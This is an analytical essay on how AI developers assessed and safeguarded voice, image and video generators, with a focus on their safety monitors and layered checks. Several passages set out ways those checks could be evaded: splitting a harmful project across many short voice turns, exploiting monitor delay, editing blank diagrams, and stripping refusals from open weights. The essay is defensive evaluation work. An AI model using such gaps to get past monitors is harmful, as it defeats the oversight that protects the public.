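GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, used one neural network for text, images and sound. OpenAI reused its text tests by converting the prompts to speech with Voice Engine, its speech generator, and playing them to the model. OpenAI then graded the words of the replies, and judged the sound only where necessary, as in tests for voice cloning.

OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses in this method. Questions containing equations or code are awkward to read aloud, so it left them out or rewrote them. GPT-4o could also give a wrong answer because Voice Engine had misread the question. And synthetic speech may not represent the speech of real users, who talk over each other, vary their intonation and call from noisy rooms.

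OpenAI tested GPT-4o's general knowledge with spoken questions on subjects including virology, college biology and computer security. It found that the model did about as well with a varied set of human voices as with OpenAI's standard ones. This shows that accents made little difference, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o could give as much technical help in speech as in text.

In its threshold evaluations, OpenAI tested biology, cybersecurity and autonomy only in text, and persuasion in both text and speech. It concluded that voice did not meaningfully increase the risks its framework covered.

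Relying on text tests was reasonable for cybersecurity, since text is a much better medium for code and GPT-4o performed poorly at hacking even in text. With hacking tools and ten attempts at each task, it solved 19% of high-school-level challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level. A mistake would matter more for biology, where GPT-4o scored 69% on questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. Spoken advice might be more useful than written advice to someone in the middle of a task, and a text test can't measure that difference.

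### The persuasion experiments

OpenAI tested spoken persuasion on more than 3,800 people in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race comfortably. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, and OpenAI compared GPT-4o with a human in each format. It measured how far their hypothetical party preferences moved, and surveyed them again a week later. It then played them clips supporting the opposing view to limit lasting influence.

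| Format | GPT-4o's immediate effect, as a share of a human's | GPT-4o's effect size after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 78% | −0.72% |
| Conversation | 65% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o's clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did. A week later, the model's effect had almost disappeared. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary of the results whether the human effect lasted longer.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion, using thresholds it had fixed in advance, but its text "marginally" reached medium risk. The text study compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it beat them in three of 12 comparisons. The two ratings don't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech than in text, because the text study measured opinions on political topics and the voice study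 measured party preference, which may be harder to change.

Comparing the model with one human speaker also leaves out how many people the model can talk to. If a human changes the minds of five listeners in every 100, a model with 65% of that effect would change about three, but it could hold 100,000 conversations and change 3,250. The fading effect is much more reassuring about an election months away than about a caller who needs an employee to believe a story for ten minutes.

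OpenAI has since dropped its persuasion category, so repeating the experiment with a newer voice model could not trigger any of OpenAI's thresholds. Google still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and a version of Gemini that talks to users would be an obvious candidate for such a test. A music generator such as Google's Lyria would not be, because it doesn't converse, and it probably isn't general enough to meet Google's definition of a frontier model.

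### GPT-Live and delegation

The next major decision about a voice model came on 8 July, in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). It covers GPT-Live-1, for paying ChatGPT users, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, for everyone else. Both can process incoming speech while they talk, so users can interrupt them.

The GPT-Live models can also delegate questions that need web search or deeper reasoning to a frontier text model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*. The voice model keeps the conversation going in the meantime, then speaks the result. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a piece also titled *Introducing GPT-Live*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the text model would be GPT-5.5 at launch and that newer models would replace it as they came out. He notes that the previous voice mode used a model from the GPT-4o era.

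Delegating tasks to GPT-5.5 greatly improved the answers that users could get from the voice model GPT-Live-1. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 45.3% for its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. The largest gains were on delegated tasks, so the score is a poor measure of the voice model's own ability.

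OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged the voice models without this help. It found that neither model, "when operating without delegation", could plausibly be High in any tracked category. OpenAI gave different reasons for each:

- In biology, users get the safeguards of the text model that does the delegated work. OpenAI also added monitors that can interrupt or end a call, and it can take action against individual users.
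- In cybersecurity, delegated work again gets the text model's safeguards. The voice models can't execute code and lack broad access to tools of their own.
- In self-improvement, OpenAI ran no tests, because both models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking "across several intelligence evaluations".

The explanation for the biological category covers safeguards and gives no evidence about the voice models' biological knowledge. OpenAI says it skipped the self-improvement tests. This may imply that it ran tests in the other two categories, but it reports no scores from them. The Safety Advisory Group may have had good evidence that outsiders can't see.

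OpenAI's explanation of cyber risk resembles the one it gave for Images 2.0, but it is more careful because it makes clear that giving the voice models more tools would weaken the argument. OpenAI says the risk is constrained "at launch" and promises to reassess its safeguards before adding tools.

The self-improvement argument holds only if GPT-5.5 Thinking is itself below the High threshold, which OpenAI doesn't state alongside the argument. Even so, the conclusion is very likely right, because a voice model that can't run code is far from able to do a research engineer's work.

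### Should OpenAI judge the model or the product?

OpenAI has good reasons to judge the voice model alone. It has already assessed the text model and built safeguards for it. If it counted the text model's abilities as the voice model's, a simple voice menu connected to a High model would also be rated High, and no one could learn anything about the menu from the label. OpenAI would also have to redo the assessment whenever it changed the text model.

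However, a novice who wants help uses the whole product, and OpenAI's framework recommends testing with the best supporting software available. OpenAI judged catastrophic risk with delegation switched off, which removed the product's most capable part. In the same card, it ran its content tests, which covered subjects such as self-harm, with delegation switched on because this matched how people would use the models.

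The choice makes little practical difference if every safeguard carries over. It matters more if the combination can give someone dangerous help that neither model's safeguards would stop.

Someone learning to bake bread might have a 20-turn conversation with a voice model. They ask for a recipe, and the voice model delegates that request to a text model. They then ask why the dough is sticky, whether to add flour and how long to wait, and the voice model answers most of these questions itself. If it delegates only two of the 20 turns, the text model's safeguards may have little information about what the person is doing. If the task were dangerous, the text model might give a general answer that its safeguards allow, and the voice model might help the user fill in the details in the other 18 turns.

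Monitoring the whole conversation could solve this problem, and OpenAI says it checks inputs and outputs as the conversation unfolds. But the monitor has to detect a harmful project from many short, ordinary exchanges. It also has to react quickly, because at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a four-second delay lets through ten words, which is enough to state a quantity and a temperature.

Spoken coaching is worth testing separately because it gives novices advice when they need it, although its usefulness depends on their noticing the problem and describing it correctly.

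Live video would reduce that limitation, because the model could spot mistakes the user had missed. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Is Retiring Two Voice Modes Dec. 11* (2026) reports that the older Advanced mode will keep handling live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live supports them. Adding video to GPT-Live would combine a much stronger text model with a view of the user's work, so it would be sensible for OpenAI to assess the whole product then, even if the voice model had not changed.

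A coaching trial could compare novices who had the text model alone, the voice model alone, or both together. If those with both did no better than those with the text model, OpenAI would have good evidence that its assessment of the text model was enough. If they did much better, assessing the models separately would have missed some of the help they give together.

### Do refusals work as well in speech?

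Inherited safeguards are useful only if they still work when people talk. When OpenAI converted its text safety tests to audio, the share of GPT-4o's replies that were not unsafe fell only from 95% to 93%. But OpenAI also saw anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o's safety behaviour less reliable. This weakness could matter more for GPT-Live, because interruptions are a central feature of it. OpenAI's red-teamers tested GPT-Live with altered audio, and OpenAI says later rounds showed that its safeguards for the problems they had found were robust.

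For GPT-Live, OpenAI also built tests from recordings that users had agreed to share. The category closest to dangerous instructions is "illicit behavior", where GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 and the older Advanced Voice model scored 0.74. Among the smaller models, the new one scored 0.94 and the older one 0.60. These gains look large partly because OpenAI built the test around cases that the older models had handled badly. On synthetic spoken prompts, both GPT-Live models scored 0.97, and both older models scored 0.63.

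The scores are encouraging about refusals in general, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the prompts, if any, concerned biological weapons or cyberattacks. The test with users' recordings included some longer conversations and repeated attempts to steer the model, so it is more relevant to coaching than a set of single questions.

### When developers choose the other model

In ChatGPT, OpenAI controls both the voice model and the text model. On 10 September, it opened GPT-Live-1 to developers for use in their own products. In those products, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026), the developers choose which text model does the delegated work, which tools it has and what software runs it. They can use GPT-6 Astra or a model from another company.

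A developer who chooses Astra connects a voice model that OpenAI considers well below High to a text model at Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says it significantly strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions, and work delegated to Astra should receive those protections. If a developer chooses another company's model, the voice product gets only the safeguards that company or the developer has added. OpenAI's July assurance about inherited safeguards therefore doesn't apply to every product built on GPT-Live-1.

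It is also unclear whether this release should have triggered the reassessment that OpenAI promised. The voice model still hands tool use to the other model, so OpenAI could say that it hasn't enabled any new tools for GPT-Live itself. But a caller may now be able to use tools that were unavailable in ChatGPT in July. OpenAI doesn't mention a reassessment in the announcement.

Developers could already build voice agents by connecting speech recognition, a language model and a speech generator. GPT-Live-1 mainly makes the conversation more natural, which adds little to a biological protocol but could help someone impersonate a colleague on the phone.

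GPT-Live-1 works over telephone lines and costs $0.05 a minute, so 1,000 such calls of five minutes each would cost $250, plus charges for the text model and tools, which OpenAI bills separately according to its developer page, *GPT-Live 1*. OpenAI limits one form of impersonation by requiring developers to apply for custom voices, and its red-teamers found that the models followed its rules on voice cloning without extra training. But a caller claiming to be from the IT department may not need to imitate a particular person's voice. OpenAI's reasoning about cyber risk in July didn't address impersonation, and neither did its reasoning for Images 2.0.

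### GPT-Live-1.1

OpenAI later replaced the two models with GPT-Live-1.1 and a lighter version called Quip. A Russian-language news report, kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, says neither showed significant threats in biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. It doesn't say whether OpenAI judged them with or without delegation. The distinction matters more than it did in July, because OpenAI's newest text models are much more capable than GPT-5.5, especially in cybersecurity.

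The new models did about as well as their predecessors on most content tests but worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence, none of which is a tracked category. Emotional reliance could still make a voice model more persuasive, since people may be more willing to follow advice from a voice they depend on. The GPT-4o experiments couldn't measure this because participants had no relationship with the model and only heard a clip or had a single conversation. A study of regular users over several months would be more informative.

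## What safeguards follow when an image generator is treated as over the threshold?

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Images 2.0 as High in biology after an expert found that a few of its pictures might help a novice. The company already checked prompts and pictures for forbidden content such as sexual or violent images. It added a biological policy to those checks and connected the results to the system it uses to find biological misuse in text conversations. It kept these safeguards for Images 2.5, although that model had scored below the threshold.

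### From the prompt to the account

In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI describes five layers of protection:

1. Before a request reaches the generator, safety classifiers check it against OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI refuses requests that break them.
2. The safety reasoning model, a separate model that OpenAI trained to apply its content policies, checks the text and any images the user has supplied. If any of them breaks a policy, the system blocks generation.
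3. The same model checks the finished image before the user sees it.
4. Automated systems and human reviewers later look through conversations for signs of biological misuse.
5. In some cases of continuing misuse, OpenAI suspends the account.

A check on the finished image can catch content that the first two layers miss. For example, someone could upload a bread-making diagram with empty boxes and ask the generator to fill them in. Neither the diagram nor the request contains a recipe, but the finished picture does. For Images 2.5, OpenAI began analyzing the prompt and uploaded images together, which could catch some of these edits earlier. It also began using language models for the first check.

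The later review can catch a person who spreads a harmful project over many requests. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says its automated systems look across conversations for unsafe patterns "that would not be clear from any single moment". OpenAI says it applies the same enforcement checks for biological risk to image users as to users of its text models, and adds the image monitor's findings to the evidence. The reviewing models have high biological capabilities, presumably because a model with little knowledge of biology would miss subtle misuse.

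A review can't take back a picture the user has already seen, but it could still happen before they finish any laboratory work, which can take weeks, as it did in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Suspending an account is less effective if the person can open another, and OpenAI offers Images 2.5 to ChatGPT users on every tier.

The Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards don't describe the security controls that OpenAI's framework also requires at High, though controls that cover all its models may be enough. OpenAI marks its images with metadata and invisible watermarks, which help people find out where a picture came from but don't stop anyone from following the instructions in it.

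### Why do images need their own biological policy?

OpenAI calls the policy "a new, image-specific variant" of its existing biological policy. The company doesn't give the wording, but a policy written for text would probably work badly on images.

OpenAI's text safeguards can allow a general explanation and block a detailed one. In a picture, much of the detail may be in the layout rather than the words. For example, a diagram for making bread might contain only a few ingredient names and numbers but still give a full recipe, because the arrows show the order of the steps and the drawings show what to do at each one. The labels in a dangerous diagram could likewise look harmless when read without the picture.

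Drawing errors also make it harder to decide what to block. If half the labels are illegible or an arrow points to the wrong part, the picture may be useless to a novice. Allowing such pictures would require a monitor that can tell a correct diagram from an incorrect one, and the user might be able to fix the mistakes with another edit. Blocking them is simpler and safer, but it means refusing some pictures that couldn't have helped anyone.

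Some pictures, such as a film poster showing scientists in protective suits, look alarming but contain no information useful to someone planning harm. A monitor that reacts to the appearance of a laboratory would block many of these pictures, but it might miss a plain diagram with no laboratory in it, which could help that person much more.

### What could OpenAI learn from 772 images?

To test the monitor for Images 2.0, OpenAI built a set of 772 images that "fell into this risk category". It reports that the monitor's recall (the share of harmful items it catches) and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) were comparable to those of its live monitors for biological risk in text. OpenAI gives no figure for either measure in the card. It makes the same comparison for Images 2.5, but doesn't give the size of the test set.

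A set of 772 harmful images is large enough to measure recall fairly well. If the monitor caught about 95% of them, the 95% interval would be:

95% ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 772) ≈ 95% ± 1.5 percentage points

The monitor would therefore probably catch between 93.5% and 96.5% of similar images. This would rule out a miss rate of one dangerous image in five, but it would not show that the image and text monitors were equally good. If OpenAI had tested the text monitor on a set of the same size, a gap of up to about two percentage points could be due to chance. Yet a monitor with 93% recall misses 40% more dangerous images than one with 95%.

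The calculation also treats the images as independent examples. Suppose OpenAI had made ten images from each of about 77 prompts, and the monitor always classified all ten the same way. The set would count as only about 77 examples, and the margin of error would be about five points. Even a narrow margin is little evidence of how the monitor would handle determined attackers if the set contains no attempts to disguise dangerous content. OpenAI doesn't say how it made the images or whether any were disguised.

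### Why does precision depend on harmless images?

If all 772 images were harmful, the test couldn't measure precision, because every flag would be correct. Precision would be 100% even for a monitor that also blocked every harmless image. OpenAI presumably used harmless images too, either within the set or alongside it. If half of the 772 were harmless, the margin of error on 95% recall would be about 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.5.

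Precision also depends on how common harmful images are. Suppose a hypothetical monitor catches 95% of harmful images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. In a test with 772 of each, it would flag about 733 harmful images and about one harmless image, for a precision of 99.9%.

Real use is very different. If one in a million of the 3 billion images a week that OpenAI reported in September were biologically dangerous, there would be 3,000 dangerous images a week, and the monitor would catch 2,850. It would also flag about 3 million harmless ones:

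2,850 ÷ (2,850 + 3,000,000) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct, even if the monitor performed as well as it did in the test. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in a million. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was that low, OpenAI would need to run it on about 3 million harmless images without a false alarm.

An easier way to measure precision would be to run the monitor on ordinary traffic and have experts check a sample of the images it flagged. This wouldn't work for recall, because the experts would have to find the few dangerous images the monitor missed among billions of others.

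Low precision matters more for some layers than for others. Blocking one harmless image in 1,000 would be a minor nuisance overall, although biology teachers and students would probably bear most of it. Human review of the flags would be impractical, because at a minute each, 3 million flags a week would take 50,000 hours, the work of 1,250 full-time reviewers.

A second automated check would help. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct ones, reviewers would receive about 30,000 false alarms and 2,565 correct ones, so about 8% of their cases would be real. OpenAI's combination of reasoning models and human reviewers may work roughly this way. Looking for repeated misuse before suspending an account should make mistaken suspensions even less likely, but a biology teacher could also set off the monitor repeatedly.

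### How do the layers work together?

OpenAI gives much fuller results for its general content rules, which cover subjects such as violence and sexual images. These results show how much one layer can add to another, but not how well the monitor recognises a dangerous biological diagram. In its April test of Images 2.0, OpenAI used an AI grader to find the images that broke its rules, then counted how many each layer would have caught.

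| | Instant (standard) mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
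| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The prompt check was weaker than the image check in both modes, but in instant mode it still caught 60 of the 87 violating images that the image check missed. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 images would have got past both, fairly close to the actual 27. Their failures might overlap more in biology if both checks missed the same obscure technical information.

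In thinking mode, the image generator produced far fewer violating images, but the safeguards caught a smaller share of them. As a result, violating images that got past the safeguards made up about the same share of all images.

The difference in recall could still matter for someone who keeps trying. If every attempt in instant mode had the same 0.9% chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one violating image. Now suppose that OpenAI suspended the account after blocking five violating images, a rule invented for this example. The chance of getting one through before the fifth block would be about 18% in instant mode:

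1 − 0.961⁵ ≈ 18%

It would be about 49% in thinking mode, although the user would need many more attempts. Suspension is therefore more useful when the live checks have high recall, because a persistent user is then likely to lose the account before getting anything harmful.

### Later content tests

OpenAI found that the safeguards for Images 2.5 would have let an unsafe image through for 1.09% of adversarial prompts to Sunburst and 1.41% of those to Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test. None of the differences from Images 2.0 was statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that the safeguards improved.

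Images 2.0 had done better in April, when undetected violations made up about 0.9% of its images. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in the September card. It may have changed the prompts, policies or grading, so figures from different cards aren't safe to compare.

The safeguards for Images 2.6 also miss some violations. Arab48 reports that, in a test with 3,077 prompts, unblocked violations made up 1.72% of Sunburst's outputs and 2.14% of Flare's. Both figures are higher than those for Images 2.5 in September, but OpenAI found no significant overall difference between the two generations in a direct comparison.

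The September results for individual subjects may be more relevant to biology than the averages. For sexual content, OpenAI blocked unsafe images for 89.1% of Sunburst prompts and missed them for 0.52%. For "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing", it blocked them for 10.2% and missed them for 2.86%. If every blocked image was unsafe, the safeguards caught more than 99% of unsafe sexual images but only about 78% of unsafe images about wrongdoing.

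The second estimate is based on only about 32 unsafe images, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low. But a difference in that direction would make sense, because nudity is visible in an image, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary to anyone who doesn't understand the information in it. Biological diagrams have the same problem, so a good average on the content tests is weak evidence that a monitor would catch them.

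### What changes for people using the API?

When developers build OpenAI's image generators into their own products through its API, the checks on prompts and images can still run on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI says it applies the biological policy to "all" Images 2.5 inputs and outputs. That should include those from the API, although OpenAI doesn't discuss API users separately in the card. However, a developer who sends a prompt straight to the generator bypasses ChatGPT's language model, which might have refused the request or made it safer. The thinking-mode results may therefore be a poor guide to how those requests are handled.

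Reviewing conversations and suspending accounts are harder when people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio* reports that Adobe has already put one of the Images 2.5 models into Firefly, its image-making product. If a Firefly user requested a dangerous diagram, OpenAI could block the request but might not know who the user was or what else they had done in Firefly. Suspending Adobe's account would cut off every other Firefly user who relied on the model. OpenAI would probably need Adobe to identify and stop the person, or at least to send an anonymous user identifier with each request.

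### Which safeguards disappear when a developer publishes the weights?

When a developer publishes a generator's weights, people can run it on their own computers. Alibaba did this with Qwen-Image in August 2025, under a licence that lets anyone modify it. Alibaba designed the model to render complex text well, an ability that image generators need to produce useful instructions.

Someone who runs Qwen-Image on their own computer sends nothing to Alibaba, so the company can't refuse the prompt, check the images, review earlier requests or suspend an account. Alibaba could supply a safety filter with the weights, but the user could remove it. OpenAI would lose all five of its layers in the same way if a thief copied the weights of Images 2.5, which is why the security controls in its framework matter.

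The only remaining protections are those inside the weights. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the generator to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI says it filters the training data for Images 2.5 to reduce personal information and harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors, but it doesn't mention biology. Users can weaken both protections by training the model further on examples they choose. Removing a refusal is probably easier than teaching the model technical knowledge it never had.

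A developer that wanted to publish the weights of a generator treated as High couldn't rely on monitoring or on limiting access to trusted people. It would therefore have to show that the generator couldn't give dangerous help even after someone had removed its refusals and trained it further. That would be difficult for a model like Images 2.0, given what the expert found.

Open-weight generators also limit the protection OpenAI's safeguards can provide. If one of them draws biological diagrams as accurately as Images 2.5, a determined person can download it and use it instead. Its developer could publish a safer version later, but couldn't delete the copies people already had.

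## What do developers publish, what must they publish, and can an outsider check it?

OpenAI and Google publish cards for their media generators. Some cards compare the generator with a capability threshold, while others cover only ordinary content rules, such as those on nudity and violence. The table shows what the two companies wrote about thresholds for 11 releases.

| Release | What the developer says about thresholds | Basis |
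|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | No evidence of significant risk, except possibly in persuasion | Scope argument |
| 4o image generation, March 2025 | No new threshold evaluations needed | Inherited from GPT-4o |
| Veo 3, May 2025 | No threshold named; "little evidence" of some risks and "limited" weapons-related ability | Own tests |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Nothing | None given |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL | Inherited from Gemini 3 Pro |
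| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | Unlikely to reach a CCL | Inherited from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, April 2026 | Nothing new; refers readers to the Veo 3 card | Comparison with Veo 3.1 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Treated as High in biology; no evidence of meaningful risk in the other categories | Expert review; scope argument |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Nothing in the first version of the card | None given |
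| GPT-Live-1 and mini, July 2026 | Could not plausibly be High without delegation | Safeguards, limited tools, comparison with GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Below High in biology and cybersecurity; treated as High in biology anyway | Own tests; scope argument for self-improvement |

None of these cards gives a score from a dangerous-capability test of the generator itself. OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-4o's voice in 2024, when it published measurements of how much the model's speech shifted people's opinions.

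### What did Google test in Veo 3?

Veo 3 is a diffusion model that makes video with sound. Google's technical report *Veo* describes tests for self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity. Google looked for ways that a video could contribute to each danger, though it could have ruled all three out of scope because a video generator can't run programs. Its testers checked whether Veo 3 could make tutorials on basic cybersecurity skills, viral clips that would raise money, or training data for harmful robots.

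The testers found little evidence of risk. Veo 3 was poor at writing text, which many kinds of misuse require, and small visual errors revealed that its videos were fake. It also tended to produce cinematic footage with frequent cuts and dramatic angles, which made it hard to create a coercive video that looked realistically low-budget. The testers considered only its ability to make deepfakes from a photograph notable, but dedicated deepfake tools did this better and gave users more control, especially over speech.

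This explanation is more useful than just reporting that the model passed, because readers can tell when the conclusion might stop being true. Better text and fewer visual errors are obvious goals for the next version of a video generator, and achieving them would remove two of Google's reasons for its conclusion.

Google also tested Veo 3 for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. Testers asked for fabricated footage of attacks, labelled educational renderings, visual comparisons of materials and footage of storage sites. They judged the results too inaccurate to "meaningfully assist bad actors in causing harm".

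None of the tests Google lists concerns chemical or biological weapons, despite the heading. Google DeepMind's shorter *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) makes this harder to notice because it reports "limited domain specific capability" for all five areas together. Anyone who read only the card would reasonably assume that Google had tested Veo 3 on biology. Google may have done so, but the technical report contains no evidence of it.

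Google included the fabricated attack footage because people might mistake it for a real event and panic, so it tested a form of deception as part of weapons risk. OpenAI's framework has no category for this. However, technical accuracy is a poor measure of the danger, because an expert might notice that an explosion looks wrong, but a frightened crowd watching a short clip on a phone probably wouldn't.

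Google doesn't say how many videos the testers made, who judged them or what result would have caused concern. It is much more precise about its test for demographic bias, in which it generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions.

Google later relied on these results for Veo 3.1 Lite. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the architecture, training data, known limitations and approach to safety. It adds only that evaluations found no "safety regression" compared with Veo 3.1. The public evidence on Veo 3.1 Lite's dangerous abilities therefore comes from tests of Veo 3, published 11 months earlier.

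The name "Lite" is little reason to think the model is less capable. It beat Veo 3.1 Fast in 54.6% of 1,000 comparisons of videos made from text, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. When the videos started from an image, it won 47.2% of 646 comparisons, too close to half to show which model is better. A model that makes better videos may also lack some of the weaknesses that reassured Google in 2025. Finding no safety regression wouldn't rule this out, because it could mean only that the model and its filters produce no more forbidden content than before.

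### Sora 2: detailed content tests and no threshold

OpenAI's system card for the first Sora briefly explained why the model posed little catastrophic risk. The *Sora 2 System Card*, published on 30 September 2025, has no such explanation and doesn't mention OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or any of its tracked categories.

It does describe a fairly thorough test of the content safeguards. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which doesn't refuse requests, and then applied its filters to the video frames, captions and audio transcripts. This tested the filters separately from the model's own refusals.

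| Category | Unsafe content missed | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |

The filters missed about one in 20 unsafe videos in the violence category. They missed far fewer in the self-harm category but blocked more than one in 20 harmless videos there.

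Outside experts from OpenAI's Red Team Network also tried to get around the safeguards. Of the subjects they tested, "wrongdoing" is probably the closest to dangerous technical help, but OpenAI gives no separate score for it.

OpenAI may have left out the framework because little in it still seemed relevant. It had seen possible risk from the first Sora only in the persuasion category, which it removed five months before Sora 2 came out. It may also have applied the scope argument to the remaining categories without saying so.

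However, Sora 2's improvements made a new explanation worthwhile. OpenAI advertised more accurate physics and synchronized audio. Accurate physics makes a video more useful for demonstrating a technique, and speech can explain what the viewer is seeing. OpenAI already had a version of Sora 2 that wouldn't refuse requests, so it could have shown an expert a sample of the model's technical videos, as it did with images from Images 2.0 less than seven months later.

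### Gemini Omni Flash: more knowledge, less detail

Gemini Omni Flash accepts text, images, audio and video, and returns video with sound. Users can edit a video by describing the changes in conversation. Google DeepMind published the model card on 19 May 2026, according to its web version, *Gemini Omni Flash*.

Google DeepMind had more reason to discuss thresholds for Omni Flash than for Veo 3. It lists audio, video and images as training data for Veo 3, and adds text for Omni Flash. It also says Omni Flash "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". A generator trained this way could have learned technical facts that video captions rarely contain.

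Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) includes no findings on weapons, cyberattacks or any Critical Capability Level (CCL). It describes human and automated red-teaming, and ethics and safety reviews before release, but gives no results from them. Google DeepMind focused on two content risks, deliberate misuse and harmful output from innocent requests.

The card refers to catastrophic risk only once, and indirectly. Google DeepMind says its approach to safety resembles the one it takes with "our other Gemini models", and links those words to its Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro. In that report, the company says it used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to work out how Gemini 3 Pro might help someone cause severe harm. It warns that its estimates of the harm are "highly uncertain".

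Google DeepMind may have included the link because it thinks the conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro also applies to Omni Flash. But it doesn't say so or name Gemini 3 Pro as the base model. A developer that relies on another model's assessment needs to state, at least, that the two models are similar enough.

Google DeepMind restricted one of Omni Flash's abilities, changing what a person in an existing video says, while it studied how to release this safely. The restriction was a sensible precaution against impersonation, and it didn't depend on a catastrophic-risk threshold.

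All of this describes the card as it stood in May. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page shows that the card was updated on 27 August. It also lists a card dated 5 November for a successor, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which generates and edits clips of up to 15 seconds (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

### What does silence mean?

A card that doesn't mention thresholds doesn't show whether anyone assessed the model. The developer may have assessed it and kept the assessment private, decided that its framework didn't apply, or never considered the question. These possibilities have very different implications for safety, but the cards could look identical.

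Both companies' frameworks allow this because each company decides for itself which generators need an assessment. Either company could remove the ambiguity by publishing its decision and the reason for it. For Sora 2, OpenAI could have written that clips of that length and accuracy couldn't give a novice meaningful help. Readers could then have examined that claim and perhaps disagreed with it.

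### Four claims that sound alike

When developers do mention catastrophic risk, they make four different claims that a hurried reader could easily take to mean the same thing.

"No evidence of risk" describes the result of a search, so its value depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a generator is above a threshold, and that the developer's tests never wrongly flag a safe one. If the tests would detect a dangerous generator nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%:

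(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

If the tests would detect the capability only half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that the model has it from 10% to about 5%. If the developer ran no tests, the chance remains 10%, but the developer could still truthfully say it had no evidence. Google did some testing before making its claim about Veo 3, while OpenAI reported no tests behind its claim about Images 2.0 and cyberattacks.

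Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image is "unlikely to reach" a capability threshold is a prediction. Like any assessment inherited from another model, it needs evidence of a close match between the two models and a wide margin below the threshold.

It would also help to know what probability a developer means by "unlikely", since many people would use the word for both 5% and 0.1%. If a developer releases 20 generators, and each independently has a 5% chance of being above a threshold, the chance that at least one is above it is about 64%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one is above it is about 2%.

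OpenAI's claim that GPT-Live-1 could not "plausibly be considered High" without delegation is stronger than a prediction that the model is unlikely to be High. To support it, OpenAI needs evidence against every realistic way the model could reach the threshold, including with skilled users and the best available settings.

Saying that a model "does not cross" a threshold is a claim about its measured ability. To support it, a developer needs to test the generator itself, make a serious effort to get its best performance, and show that the result, including its margin of error, falls below a level chosen in advance. OpenAI made this claim about Images 2.5 in biology and cybersecurity but published no scores. The claim is easier to disprove than the others because one sound test result above the threshold would contradict it.

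"Treated as High" describes a decision about safeguards, and OpenAI could make that decision for Images 2.5 even after finding the model below the threshold. The decision requires a reason for concern, even a weak one, and good evidence that the safeguards work.

The four claims don't form a scale from safest to most dangerous. A model that a developer treats as High after careful testing may be less dangerous than one for which it has "no evidence of risk" because the developer never looked for any.

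### Who made the decision, and was anyone outside involved?

The cards also differ in how much they reveal about the people behind each conclusion.

| Card | Decision-maker named | Outside involvement described |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | External red-teamers, with no subjects given |
| Sora 2 | None | Red Team Network, on content and safeguards |
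| Images 2.0 | None | One bioweapons expert, who may or may not have been outside OpenAI |
| Gemini Omni Flash (May version) | None | None clearly identified |
| GPT-Live | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | External red-teamers, on subjects such as impersonation and self-harm |
| Images 2.5 | None | None |

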